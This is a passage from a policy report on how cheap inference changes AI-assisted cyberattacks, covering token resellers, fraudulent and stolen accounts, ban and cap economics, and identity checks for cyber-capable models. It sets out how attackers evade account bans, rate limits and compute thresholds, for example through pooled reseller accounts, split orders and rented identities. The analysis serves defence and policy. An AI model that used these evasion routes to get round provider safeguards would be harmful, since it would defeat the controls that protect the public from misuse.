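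*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) lists CrowdStrike's recommendations, which include installing updates on internet-facing equipment, replacing old keys, restricting what each account may do, and putting monitoring software on internal servers as well as staff computers. Most of this advice predates language models. It still works when inference is cheap because it removes the weakness itself. Once an organisation has replaced a stolen key, for example, the old one won't let an agent in, however many attempts the attacker can afford.

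Cheap inference does make neglected servers more likely to be attacked. Suppose that checking one forgotten server takes a person two hours, at $50 an hour, and that one such server in 500 has a usable weakness. Finding one then costs $50,000, so few attackers would bother. An agent that spends five million tokens on each server at $0.14 per million finds one for $350. At GPT-4's old price, the same search would have cost $75,000, more than paying a person to do it. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why obscurity no longer protects organisations that did little else to secure their servers.

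The South Korean breaches fit that pattern. At one bank the attacker got in through a service that lets brokers check on loan applications, and at another through a system that supports employees' mobile work. The FBI noted that ARTEX is good at finding systems that receive less attention, such as supplier portals, old services and software built by separate departments. A bank can lose 25,000 customers' records through such a system even if it guards its main systems well.

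The attacks that the NCSC judged preventable still succeeded against banks and foreign ministries, which have more reason and more money than most organisations to follow its advice. Keeping track of every old key and minor server in a large organisation is tedious and never ends. The NCSC's judgement also covers only the attacks it knew about. If other attackers used unknown flaws and left few traces, their victims would be missing from its evidence.

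### Noisy attacks and quick responses

The attacks were at least easy to notice, because ARTEX's agents search exhaustively and make many attempts, which sets off alarms. But according to the FBI, some intrusions took less than three hours from the choice of target to privileged access, meaning control over important parts of the system. A security team that looks at its alerts once a day has only about a one in eight chance of doing so during a given three-hour period. Detection therefore helps mainly where someone is always on duty, or where software can cut off a suspicious account by itself. Such software can also shut out legitimate users, which is the problem Chismon raised.

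At a pharmaceutical company, Vapor Panda's operator told the agents to look for computers without CrowdStrike's software and work from those. This is some evidence that the software was an obstacle where it was installed, though the account comes from CrowdStrike, which sells it. It also means that monitoring only some computers mostly moves the intruder to the unmonitored ones.

The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be quieter. To avoid attention, an agent has to make fewer attempts or spread them over a longer time, which loses some of the advantage of cheap tokens. A patient attacker could compensate by targeting many organisations at once, with a few careful attempts at each. Defenders would then have to notice much fainter signs, and unchanged keys and forgotten servers would remain just as useful to the intruder.

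## Resold and stolen model access: rate limits and account bans

The attacker who broke into South Korean banks in 2026 probably bought access to DeepSeek through a middleman. DeepSeek was already cheap, but other resellers offer the most capable American models at about a tenth of list price. Their customers also don't have to replace accounts that the provider closes. This weakens rate limits, spending caps and bans, which all apply to individual accounts.

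### Leading models at a tenth of the price

Most of the documented trade serves customers in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access to their models. The reseller runs a server abroad, passes each customer's requests to the provider through accounts the reseller controls, and takes payment in yuan. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports a usual price of one yuan, about 14 cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens, and discounts of 70% to 90%.

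Some sellers charge even less. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) tracked 49 resellers and found median discounts of 94% to 98% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60), which is less than two cents per dollar of usage. Lenhard gives the price as 13 cents per dollar, apparently by mistaking yuan for dollars.

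Criminals can find similar prices elsewhere. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told the *Financial Times* that underground sellers offered access to Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models at up to 97% off, according to 华尔街见闻 (2026), in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*. Brokers who buy start-ups' unused credits offer smaller discounts, around 40% to 50% in a pitch that Lenhard (2026) reproduces in *Who Are the Token Brokers?*

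Resellers can charge so little because they pay little or nothing for much of what they sell. Some open accounts in bulk to collect the free credit that providers give new customers. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes one reseller that pools accounts with a $100 sign-up bonus and charges 5% to 15% of the official price per token. If each account cost the reseller $5 (an assumed figure), its tokens would cost 5% of the official price, and even its lowest price would cover that. Other resellers use stolen cards, reverse their payments after using the tokens, or split one flat-rate subscription among many customers.

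Resellers can also make money by selling their customers' requests and the models' answers, which all pass through their servers. Qian reports that several Chinese developers described these records as the real source of profit, because other companies can train models on them. Nobody has verified how common such sales are.

### Customers and size

There is no reliable estimate of the whole market. One anonymous forum user quoted by Lenhard called copying American models a multi-billion-yuan industry, but offered no evidence. Narrower counts are more useful. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the leading storefront for Claude access had completed more than 50,000 transactions. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who told reporters that six of its about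 30 tenants were in this business. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) reports that resellers were still advertising openly in late November.

Most customers seem to want ordinary work done cheaply. Qian lists programmers, students, professors, hobbyists and companies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. The operators of 15 services did not reveal who they were, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the paper was finished.

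This ordinary demand makes misuse harder to find, because a provider sees programming questions, translations and perhaps an attacker's requests all coming from the same reseller's account. The demand also keeps resellers in business, whether or not any criminals buy from them.

### What buyers really get

The advertised discount overstates the saving. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models sold by three of the resellers, using a method that identifies a model by its answers to chosen questions. Eleven (46%) failed the test, and another three answered noticeably differently from the official model. On a set of medical questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84%, while the resellers' versions scored about 37%. The test is probabilistic and cannot prove that a reseller deliberately swapped the model, but a buyer who needs a leading model for a difficult intrusion cannot be sure of getting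 one.

Resold access also saves less when it is used for agents. Qian notes that a reseller who keeps switching accounts loses the provider's discount for cached input. With 90% of the input cached, as in the earlier examples, a customer who buys from the provider pays an average of 19% of list price. A reseller's customer who pays 10% of list price for every token therefore saves 47%, not 90%. At 30% of list price, the reseller would charge more than the provider.

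An attacker also has to trust the reseller with a full record of the attack. The reseller could sell that record, use it for blackmail or hand it to the police. So where Claude is legally available, a reseller appeals to attackers mainly because it doesn't require identification, and for jobs that gain little from stored input.

### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

The best-documented case of large-scale use through fraudulent accounts concerns distillation, not consumer fraud or hacking. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities this way. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude.

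Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly sought Claude's skill at programming and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and those grades can serve as a training signal.

The companies reached Claude through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

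Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent similar requests with coordinated timing. A request for careful data analysis can look harmless on its own but suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Anthropic then used IP addresses, technical details of the requests and information from other companies to work out who was responsible. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during that time, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

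This account comes from Anthropic, which is accusing its competitors, and opinions differ on how much the copying helped them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls DeepSeek's share negligible but says the total could meaningfully improve a model's later training. The case is still good evidence about account limits, because Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate how many fraudulent accounts it had missed.

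### Why limits on each account did not help

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in a later campaign, between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 1,150 per account, or 26 a day if every account was active for all 45 days. A programmer's agent can make 26 requests in a few minutes.

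Many accounts probably didn't last the whole campaign. If each was active for only five days, it would have averaged 230 exchanges a day, which is still unremarkable for a programmer. A daily limit low enough to stop these accounts would therefore have stopped many honest customers too.

Vapor Panda's planning agents used 1.4 billion tokens for one intrusion. At one 50,000-token request every ten seconds, they would use about 430 million tokens a day. If a rate limit held each account to two million tokens a day, the group would need about 216 accounts at once. The reseller network that Anthropic described had almost a hundred times as many.

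### Deriving the effective price

An attacker who buys accounts pays for tokens and for replacing the accounts that the provider closes. Let P be the list price per million tokens, A the cost of a replacement account and T the number of tokens, in millions, that the attacker gets from each account before a ban. To use N million tokens, the attacker needs N/T accounts and pays N·P + (N/T)·A altogether. Dividing by N gives the effective price per million tokens:

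P + A/T

If the attacker uses r million tokens a day and the account lasts D days, T is r × D. A rate limit lowers r, and a faster ban lowers D. Halving either one doubles the amount that accounts add to the price per token, so a provider that closes fraudulent accounts twice as quickly can double its daily limit without making tokens cheaper for the attacker.

If an account costs $5 and yields ten million tokens, it adds 50 cents to the cost of each million tokens. The table shows the effect of this at different list prices, and the effect if the provider closes accounts ten times sooner.

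| List price per million tokens | Effective price, ban after 10 million tokens | Accounts' share | Effective price, ban after 1 million tokens | Accounts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $10.50 | 5% | $15.00 | 33% |
| $1.00 | $1.50 | 33% | $6.00 | 83% |
| $0.20 | $0.70 | 71% | $5.20 | 96% |
| $0.02 | $0.52 | 96% | $5.02 | nearly 100% |

Accounts are a minor expense when the list price is $10, but they are most of the attacker's cost when it is 20 cents, the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna. At that price, another tenfold cut would save the attacker only 26%. As list prices fall towards zero, the effective price falls towards A/T, so what attackers pay depends less on the list price and more on how quickly the provider closes their accounts and how much new ones cost.

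The assumed values are plausible. Interconnects estimates that the copying campaign used 150 to 400 billion tokens, or 6 to 17 million per account. T may have been higher, because some accounts could have stayed active after the campaign or also served other customers. For A, DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that sells verified email and social media accounts for $2.10 to $40. An account with an AI provider may cost more, since it usually requires a payment method.

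### Where bans hurt least

Buying accounts doubles an attacker's cost per token if the provider bans each one after T = A/P tokens, where A is the price of an account and P is the price per token. If accounts cost $5, that is 25 million tokens for Luna and 625,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which Willison lists at $8 per million input tokens. An agent that reads 50,000 tokens at every step reaches 625,000 in 13 steps, which leaves the provider very little time to notice anything wrong.

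Bans therefore raise the price of cheap models by a much larger percentage than the price of the best ones. But cheap models are the easiest to replace. In the earlier example, tokens from a small open-weight model on a busy rented chip cost 43 cents per million. If bans push Luna's effective price to 70 cents, an attacker who can keep a chip busy saves money by leaving OpenAI's service, and OpenAI loses the chance to inspect the requests. Musser's limit on what monitoring can cost an attacker applies to bans too. An attacker who needs a model as good as Fable 5.2 has no open substitute, but accounts add only 6% to its price.

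By the same formula, bans add little to the cost of attacks that need few tokens. Ten million tokens are enough for about 15,000 messages of 500 words, so a $5 account that lasts that long adds about 33 cents per thousand messages. To add one cent per message, the provider would have to close the account after 500 messages. By comparison, money mules took 17 cents per email in the earlier phishing example. Bans are therefore a real expense for someone searching through software or attacking networks with agents, but a fraudster who writes emails would hardly notice them.

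### Spending caps in dollars and in tokens

Many limits are set in dollars, so they loosen when prices fall. A $100 cap allows ten million tokens at $10 per million and a hundred million at $1 per million. A cap set in tokens allows the same amount of text at any price.

The difference carries over to the effective price. Suppose the provider misses the abuse, and each account simply stops working when it reaches a spending cap of C dollars. The attacker gets T = C/P million tokens from it, and the effective price becomes

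P + A·P/C = P × (1 + A/C)

If each account costs $5 and is capped at $100 of token spending, buying accounts adds 5% to the cost of the tokens, however cheap they become. If the cap is instead 10 million tokens per account, buying accounts adds 50 cents per million tokens, whatever the list price.

| List price per million tokens | Tokens allowed by a $100 cap | Effective price with a $100 cap | Effective price with a cap of 10 million tokens |
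|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 10 million | $10.50 | $10.50 |
| $1.00 | 100 million | $1.05 | $1.50 |
| $0.20 | 500 million | $0.21 | $0.70 |
| $0.02 | 5 billion | $0.021 | $0.52 |

The calculation assumes that an account is useless once it reaches the cap. If the cap resets every month and the provider has not closed the account, the attacker can wait and use the account again, which weakens both kinds of cap.

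Free credit, like a spending cap, allows more usage as prices fall. A $5 credit for new customers buys half a million input tokens at $10 per million, but 25 million at Luna's price. If a provider cuts its prices and leaves its sign-up offer unchanged, every fraudulent account gets more tokens to use or resell.

A token cap also becomes less effective over time. Anthropic's smart-contract study found that newer models need fewer tokens for the same exploit, so the same cap allows more exploits. Ten million tokens from Fable 5.2 are worth more to an intruder than ten million from Luna. Providers would have to set a separate cap for each model and lower the caps as models become more efficient, while customers who use agents ask for higher ones.

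Dollar caps still prevent unexpected bills, which is what customers usually want from them. With a $1,000 cap, a company loses at most $1,000 to a thief whatever tokens cost, but the cap doesn't limit what the thief can do with those tokens.

### Stolen accounts

Most of these cost calculations don't apply to thieves who use somebody else's account, because the victim pays for the tokens. They usually steal an API key, a secret code that lets a program use the account. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, many providers set no limit on an account's tokens and send the bill later, so customers may not notice the theft for weeks. In some cases that Unit 42 investigated, thieves connected exposed keys to a reseller's service within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes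 a smaller customer, a software architect, who received a $25,000 bill.

At Fable 5.2's input price, $1 million buys 125 billion tokens, enough for 89 intrusions as large as the one by Vapor Panda. If a thief paid $1,000 for a stolen key and used it for that many tokens, the key would add less than a cent per million tokens to the thief's costs. So the main defence against stolen keys is a spending cap on the legitimate customer's account. Unit 42 recommends spending limits that alert the owner to unusual use, but warns that thieves who take over a developer's main account can remove the limits and turn off the alerts.

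Cancelling leaked keys quickly also helps. In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein found 647 keys in files that people had uploaded to a public malware-scanning service, and about 99.5% of them no longer worked. Fishbein suspects that providers search the service for their own keys and cancel them automatically. But many of the files were old, so this is little evidence of how long a freshly stolen key lasts. That matters because a thief who starts using a key within minutes needs it to work for only a few hours.

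Some attackers use models without an account that an AI provider could ban. Hultquist said criminals and state-backed groups were breaking into companies' cloud servers and running their own models there, at the victims' expense. Only the server's owner is likely to notice the extra computing.

### How resellers absorb bans

Resellers build the cost of bans into their prices. CNAS reports that one large reseller openly lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses, and Hultquist described sellers who replace closed accounts for free. Qian writes that suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. The customer may not notice the ban, because the reseller sends the next request through another account.

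Pooling also makes accounts cheaper per token. A small attacker who buys a $5 account but needs only a million tokens leaves most of its capacity unused. A reseller can serve many customers from the same account until the provider closes it, and charge each of them a small part of its cost.

Resale prices give a rough idea of how little bans cost resellers. A reseller who sells Fable 5.2's input tokens for a tenth of list price receives 80 cents per million, which has to cover replacement accounts and all other expenses. If the reseller breaks even, A/T is below 80 cents per million tokens. A/T could be higher if the reseller secretly supplies a cheaper model or also makes money by selling customers' data.

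Opinions differ on whether providers can do much about this. According to Lenhard's advice, as summarised in *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (Papp, 2026), resellers depend on getting tokens for almost nothing, so every obstacle raises their costs and encourages them to look for an easier target. Uren expects resellers to adapt to anything short of an outright ban on selling the models, because the trade is so profitable.

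Both could be right. At Fable 5.2's list price, 1.4 billion input tokens would cost $11,200 without a discount for stored text. A reseller charging a tenth of the list price would ask $1,120. If tougher enforcement doubled the reseller's price, the attacker would pay $2,240. That would not deter a foreign intelligence service, but it might discourage someone with no clear plan for making money. Providers can also raise A by requiring stronger proof of identity from customers.

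The larger Alibaba campaign began about two months after Anthropic announced better detection and stricter checks on the kinds of account that fraudsters used most. Its accounts averaged about 70% more exchanges than those in the earlier campaigns. If the exchanges were of similar length and accounts cost the same, A/T fell by about 40%. This gives no sign that accounts had become a serious obstacle, though it does not prove that enforcement got worse, because the earlier campaigns involved different companies.

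### The cost to honest heavy users

Tighter limits would reduce T for attackers, but many honest customers now use as many tokens as attackers do. An agent that reads 50,000 tokens every ten seconds uses ten million in just over half an hour. A software company searching its own code for flaws may need hundreds of millions. If it hits a limit halfway through, any flaws in the code it hasn't yet searched stay open.

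Bans can also hit the victims of theft. A British consultant noticed usage rising on his Claude subscription while everything he had connected to it was switched off. Anthropic concluded that an outside service had probably been using his account for other people's requests. It suspended the account and refunded £44.49, as Сизов (2026) recounts in *Хакери крадуть токени Claude у передплатників*. The suspension cut off the thief, but the consultant said it harmed his business, which relied on Claude for much of its daily work.

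The strictest limit on model access is to sell it to nobody. The United States briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 and lifted them by the end of June. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese companies from copying the models, but only because practically nobody else could use the models either.

A less drastic approach is to give new accounts a low token limit and raise it as they establish a record of normal use and payment, much as email providers are stricter with unfamiliar senders. If a new account could use only one million tokens in its first week and the provider caught most fraudulent accounts by then, a $5 account would add $5 to the cost of each million tokens, instead of 50 cents. Established customers would be unaffected, but an honest newcomer with a large project would have to wait. Thieves would also have more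 reason to steal old accounts, which have good records and high limits.

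## Identity checks on customers

When a provider closes a fraudulent account, the person behind it can usually open another under a new name. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to make that harder by verifying the customer's identity. An AI company may ask for a passport or a business registration number before it sells access to a model. A cloud company can check customers who rent its chips to run their own models.

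### How a check changes the attacker's profit

KYC makes new accounts more expensive, links accounts that belong to the same person, and makes it possible to punish that person. In the condition from the first section, an attempt pays if

p·v > i + o + q·F

The cost of accounts is part of i because it raises the effective price of tokens. If an attacker pays $100 for an identity, the most that scam insiders quoted, and the provider closes the account after ten million tokens, the identity adds $10 per million tokens. If the account stays open for the 1.4 billion tokens that Vapor Panda's planning agents used in one intrusion, the identity adds only seven cents per million. Without monitoring, an identity check therefore adds only a small one-off cost for the attacker.

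Linking accounts raises F, the cost of detection to the attacker. Suppose an attacker holds 20 accounts that cost $5 each, and the provider has a 5% chance of detecting misuse on each one. Without linking, the attacker expects to lose one account, worth $5. With linking, a single detection closes all 20, worth $100. The chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the expected loss is $64. Linking also lets the provider apply one rate limit to the person, who would otherwise get 20 times the allowance. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggests that OpenAI began asking business customers for photo identification partly to link accounts, since the check would tie each developer to one organisation.

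Punishment can raise F much further. Suppose the provider detects one attempt in 50. An anonymous attacker who loses a $5 account each time expects to lose ten cents per attempt. If one detection in ten instead leads to prosecution, and the attacker would pay $50,000 to avoid being prosecuted, the expected penalty is $100 per attempt, and cheaper tokens don't reduce it. But the penalty is close to zero for hackers who work for a foreign state, or for someone who used another person's passport.

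### OpenAI's Daybreak

The most developed checks control access to models with strong hacking abilities. They address the problem that professional testers and attackers make the same requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had been refusing a high share of requests from many defenders.

OpenAI responded with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers the company introduced in August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen security-related requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main general-purpose model at the time. Daybreak Red adds access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and perform better at some hacking tasks.

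OpenAI measured how often each would respond to advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filters and 2.0% without, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. An impostor seeking help with the most sensitive work would therefore gain almost nothing from Blue but a great deal from Red. The test measured how often the models helped, not whether their help would work against a real target.

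Individuals who want to join OpenAI's trusted cyber access programme must pass a government ID check and know-your-customer screening, have a paid plan, and log in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI refuses anyone under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region. Organisations go through a separate process. To use the newer GPT-6 Cyber, they need a further approval and must send their requests from an approved internet address.

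The security key protects honest members from password theft. It is weaker against a member who rents out their identity, because the member can hand over the key as well. The address list is a better obstacle to renting, because an outsider would also have to send requests through the approved organisation's network.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began with a closed group. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use its unreleased model Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. More than 40 others also received access. In October Anthropic opened its most capable models to a wider group of applicants, in three tiers that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

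| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Examples of permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of power grids or interbank transfers |
| Approved users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
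| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. Red Team applicants must provide further evidence. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and produce a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier with the US government.

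Several of the rules would hinder the reselling described in the previous section. An approved security firm needs separate permission to use the models for its clients. Even then, its staff must review the results and pass on only finished work, so the clients never prompt the model themselves. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in the Red Team or Specialized tier, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit. By default, Anthropic also keeps records of what members do so that it can look for misuse.

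Stolen API keys are a harder problem, because the thief can use access that was approved for the victim. Defense Access requires organisations to replace keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would still work for three and a half days on average, and some thieves in the earlier cases began using keys within minutes. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys in this tier from 15 December 2026.

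### What the programmes have achieved

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by early September 2026. OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations such as water utilities and community banks. Anthropic's programme grew too, according to the title of Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*.

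The restricted models have found many serious flaws. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater control, all in the core of another widely used operating system. But the companies' own staff did some of this work, and defenders have also achieved a lot with models that anyone can buy. CyberScoop reports that Claude Security, a scanning product then based on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8, had helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

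These figures measure the benefit of giving defenders good models, not how many attackers the checks kept out. Measuring the latter would require at least a count of the impostors who applied and of those who got through. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the extra information the company collects is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

At least one group got around the restrictions on Mythos within weeks. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that outsiders had gained access to the model, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly used the model continuously, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's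 systems. Stricter checks on customers would not have helped, because none of them had applied as customers.

### Identifying cloud customers

An attacker who runs a downloaded model never deals with the company that made it, but may still have to rent chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to identify certain customers. They were mainly concerned with the development of the most advanced models. The government would set a threshold for the amount of computing, and providers would keep records and report high-risk customers above it. They wanted the threshold to be "dynamic", so that it would keep catching frontier developers without burdening everyone else. They also called for similar rules in other countries.

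On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that the duty would extend to foreign resellers of American cloud services, and providers would also have to report when customers used their services for large AI training runs. The commerce secretary could exempt some providers and impose bans or conditions on customers from particular countries.

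Steptoe points out that the proposal imposed no immediate obligations. The department invited comments until 29 April 2024 and would consider them before issuing a final rule. The proposal's legal basis has since weakened. The identity checks go back to a January 2021 executive order, but the training reports implemented President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The status of the remaining plan is uncertain.

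The duty to check every foreign customer's identity would not have weakened as attacks came to need less computing, because it applied to orders of any size. It would still have missed attackers who operated through an American company. The duty to report large training runs would have missed nearly all the misuse described so far, because the attackers used models that somebody else had trained.

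Running a model takes about two operations per token for each active parameter. DeepSeek's model with 37 billion active parameters would therefore need about 10²⁰ operations to process 1.4 billion tokens. That is one hundred-thousandth of the EU AI Act's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

### Why thresholds erode

A government could instead set a threshold for renting chips, whatever the customer does with them. The difficulty is that the computing needed for a given attack keeps falling. If an attack now needs M times the threshold and efficiency improves g-fold a year, the attack falls below the threshold after

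ln M / ln g

years. Take a campaign of 200 intrusions, each with as many tokens as the one by Vapor Panda. In the earlier example, one such intrusion kept a rented H100 chip busy for 194 hours, so the campaign would need 38,800 hours and cost about $120,000. Suppose that cloud companies must identify anyone who rents more than 10,000 H100-hours in a month. The table shows how long the rule would work if software and model design keep improving about threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' results imply.

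| Years after the rule begins | H100-hours needed | Above 10,000 hours? | Threshold that would keep the original margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38,800 | Yes | 10,000 |
| 1 | 12,900 | Yes | 3,300 |
| 2 | 4,300 | No | 1,100 |
| 3 | 1,400 | No | 370 |

The campaign drops below the threshold after about 15 months. Lowering the threshold tenfold would delay this by only 2.1 years. The attacker could also avoid the wait by splitting the work into four orders of 9,700 hours from different providers, each under the original limit. Providers would have to share customer records to notice the split.

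Better software weakens a threshold set in operations, but a threshold set in money would also weaken as chips get cheaper. With chips of a given performance getting 30% cheaper a year, the same campaign would fall below a spending threshold of $31,000 (the cost of 10,000 hours) in about 11 months.

Regulators could lower the threshold each year. To keep up with the falling cost of the attack in this example, it would have to drop to 370 hours after three years, which is one chip for 15 days and costs about $1,150. Many students and small companies rent that much, so the rule would require checks on almost everybody. Egan and Heim's threshold is meant to single out leading developers, who use more computing over time, so it would normally have to rise. A single threshold therefore cannot both single out those developers and catch an attack that keeps getting cheaper.

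### Privacy and wrongful refusals

Verification requires customers to give sensitive documents to the provider or an outside company, either of which could lose them. Some customers must also let the provider store their requests, which may describe unrepaired flaws in their own systems. Anthropic exempts some organisations from storage and plans to let others keep the records in cloud systems they control, though this would give Anthropic less direct control over the evidence.

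Honest people can also fail a check without learning why. In the forum post *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer said they sent documents to the verification company Persona in August 2025 and were told the documents were valid, but OpenAI then refused access without explanation. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, another user said they had used Daybreak Blue for more than a month when a fault at OpenAI ended their approval. The user applied again as instructed but was ruled ineligible, and support staff could not change the result. These are individual accounts, but OpenAI has acknowledged the fault in the second case and apologised.

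Even a fairly accurate check can refuse more honest applicants than attackers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are attackers, and the check rejects 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. It turns away 90 attackers and 495 honest people, and lets in ten attackers. Those errors might be acceptable for a model that can break into a bank, but they would not be for a chatbot that writes emails. A working appeal to a human reviewer would reduce the harm to honest applicants, as would Anthropic's practice of letting rejected applicants try again after seven days with better evidence.

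Rules about age, country and equipment exclude people regardless of their intentions. A researcher in an unsupported region may turn to a reseller or an open-weight model, neither of which offers the protections of the official programme. Anthropic's Red Team tier also excludes independent testers, although they can apply for Defense Access.

### Forged and rented identities

People can pass a check based only on documents by using a stolen passport or a willing front man. Providers can also ask for evidence that takes time to create, such as a public record of finding flaws, or the full year of registration that Anthropic expects of small testing firms. A criminal who loses such an identity can't replace it the next day. These requirements would mostly just delay a state, because its intelligence service could prepare several front companies in advance. It could also bribe or hack an approved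 customer.

Approved access becomes more valuable to thieves as models become more capable, and verification limits that access to a limited number of accounts. The programmes therefore depend on their members' own security. Anthropic requires Red Team members to run background checks and use devices that the organisation controls.

### Small providers and foreign alternatives

Identity checks have a fixed cost, which falls hardest on small companies and small orders. If a check costs $20 (an assumed figure), it takes 20% of the revenue from a customer who spends $100 and 0.02% from one who spends $100,000. i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, asked in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models when deciding what to report. That would be cheap, but an attacker can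 lie. A false statement could still help prosecutors if they can identify who made it and bring a case.

Attackers can also rent chips from companies outside the reach of American law. If foreign providers don't check their customers, strict American rules may mainly cost American companies business. This is why Egan and Heim wanted countries to align their rules. Most countries with large data centres would have to take part.

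Others can avoid identity checks by using their own hardware, such as a gaming computer, instead of a cloud company's. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, considers it impractical to prevent sophisticated users from misusing models because open models are already powerful enough for many purposes. He concludes that policy should concentrate on the consequences of misuse.

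### Checks only for the most capable models

The best reply to these objections is to check few people. Most customers never need a model that will write exploits. Anthropic's ordinary models can review code and fix known problems without approval, and the companies can reserve their strictest checks for offensive work. Like bans, checks do little to stop attackers who can easily switch to another model, so they are most useful when attackers need the best one.

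Some defenders can benefit from a restricted model without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools in which the model works in the background and the customer receives only a patch or an alert, and cannot ask the model to develop an exploit. Claude Security uses Mythos 5 this way to scan a customer's own code. This reduces the need to know exactly who each user is, but a thief who uploads somebody else's code can still use the list of flaws.

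A fall in token prices does not help an attacker whom the provider excludes. At launch, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after the free credits. Cutting those prices tenfold would have made defenders' work cheaper without giving anyone else access. The protection ends when a comparable model becomes available without the same controls. Help Net Security reports that when Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. According to Rescorla, the best Chinese models, which are open-weight, have historically lagged by about six months to a year.

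The checks therefore allow time for repairs. A six-month lead would cover the 71 days that PHP's developers needed for their critical fix and leave owners almost four months to install the update, but it would not protect servers whose owners never install it.

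## Automated monitoring and human review

An identity check happens once, but an approved customer may later turn to fraud, or a thief may take over the account. To notice either, a provider has to monitor what people ask its models to do and what the models produce.

Providers use several layers of protection. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, separate programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden, screen requests and answers and can stop an answer partway through. Other software looks for links between accounts, which is how Anthropic found the copying campaigns against Claude. People then investigate the most suspicious cases and decide whether to close accounts, warn victims or inform the authorities.

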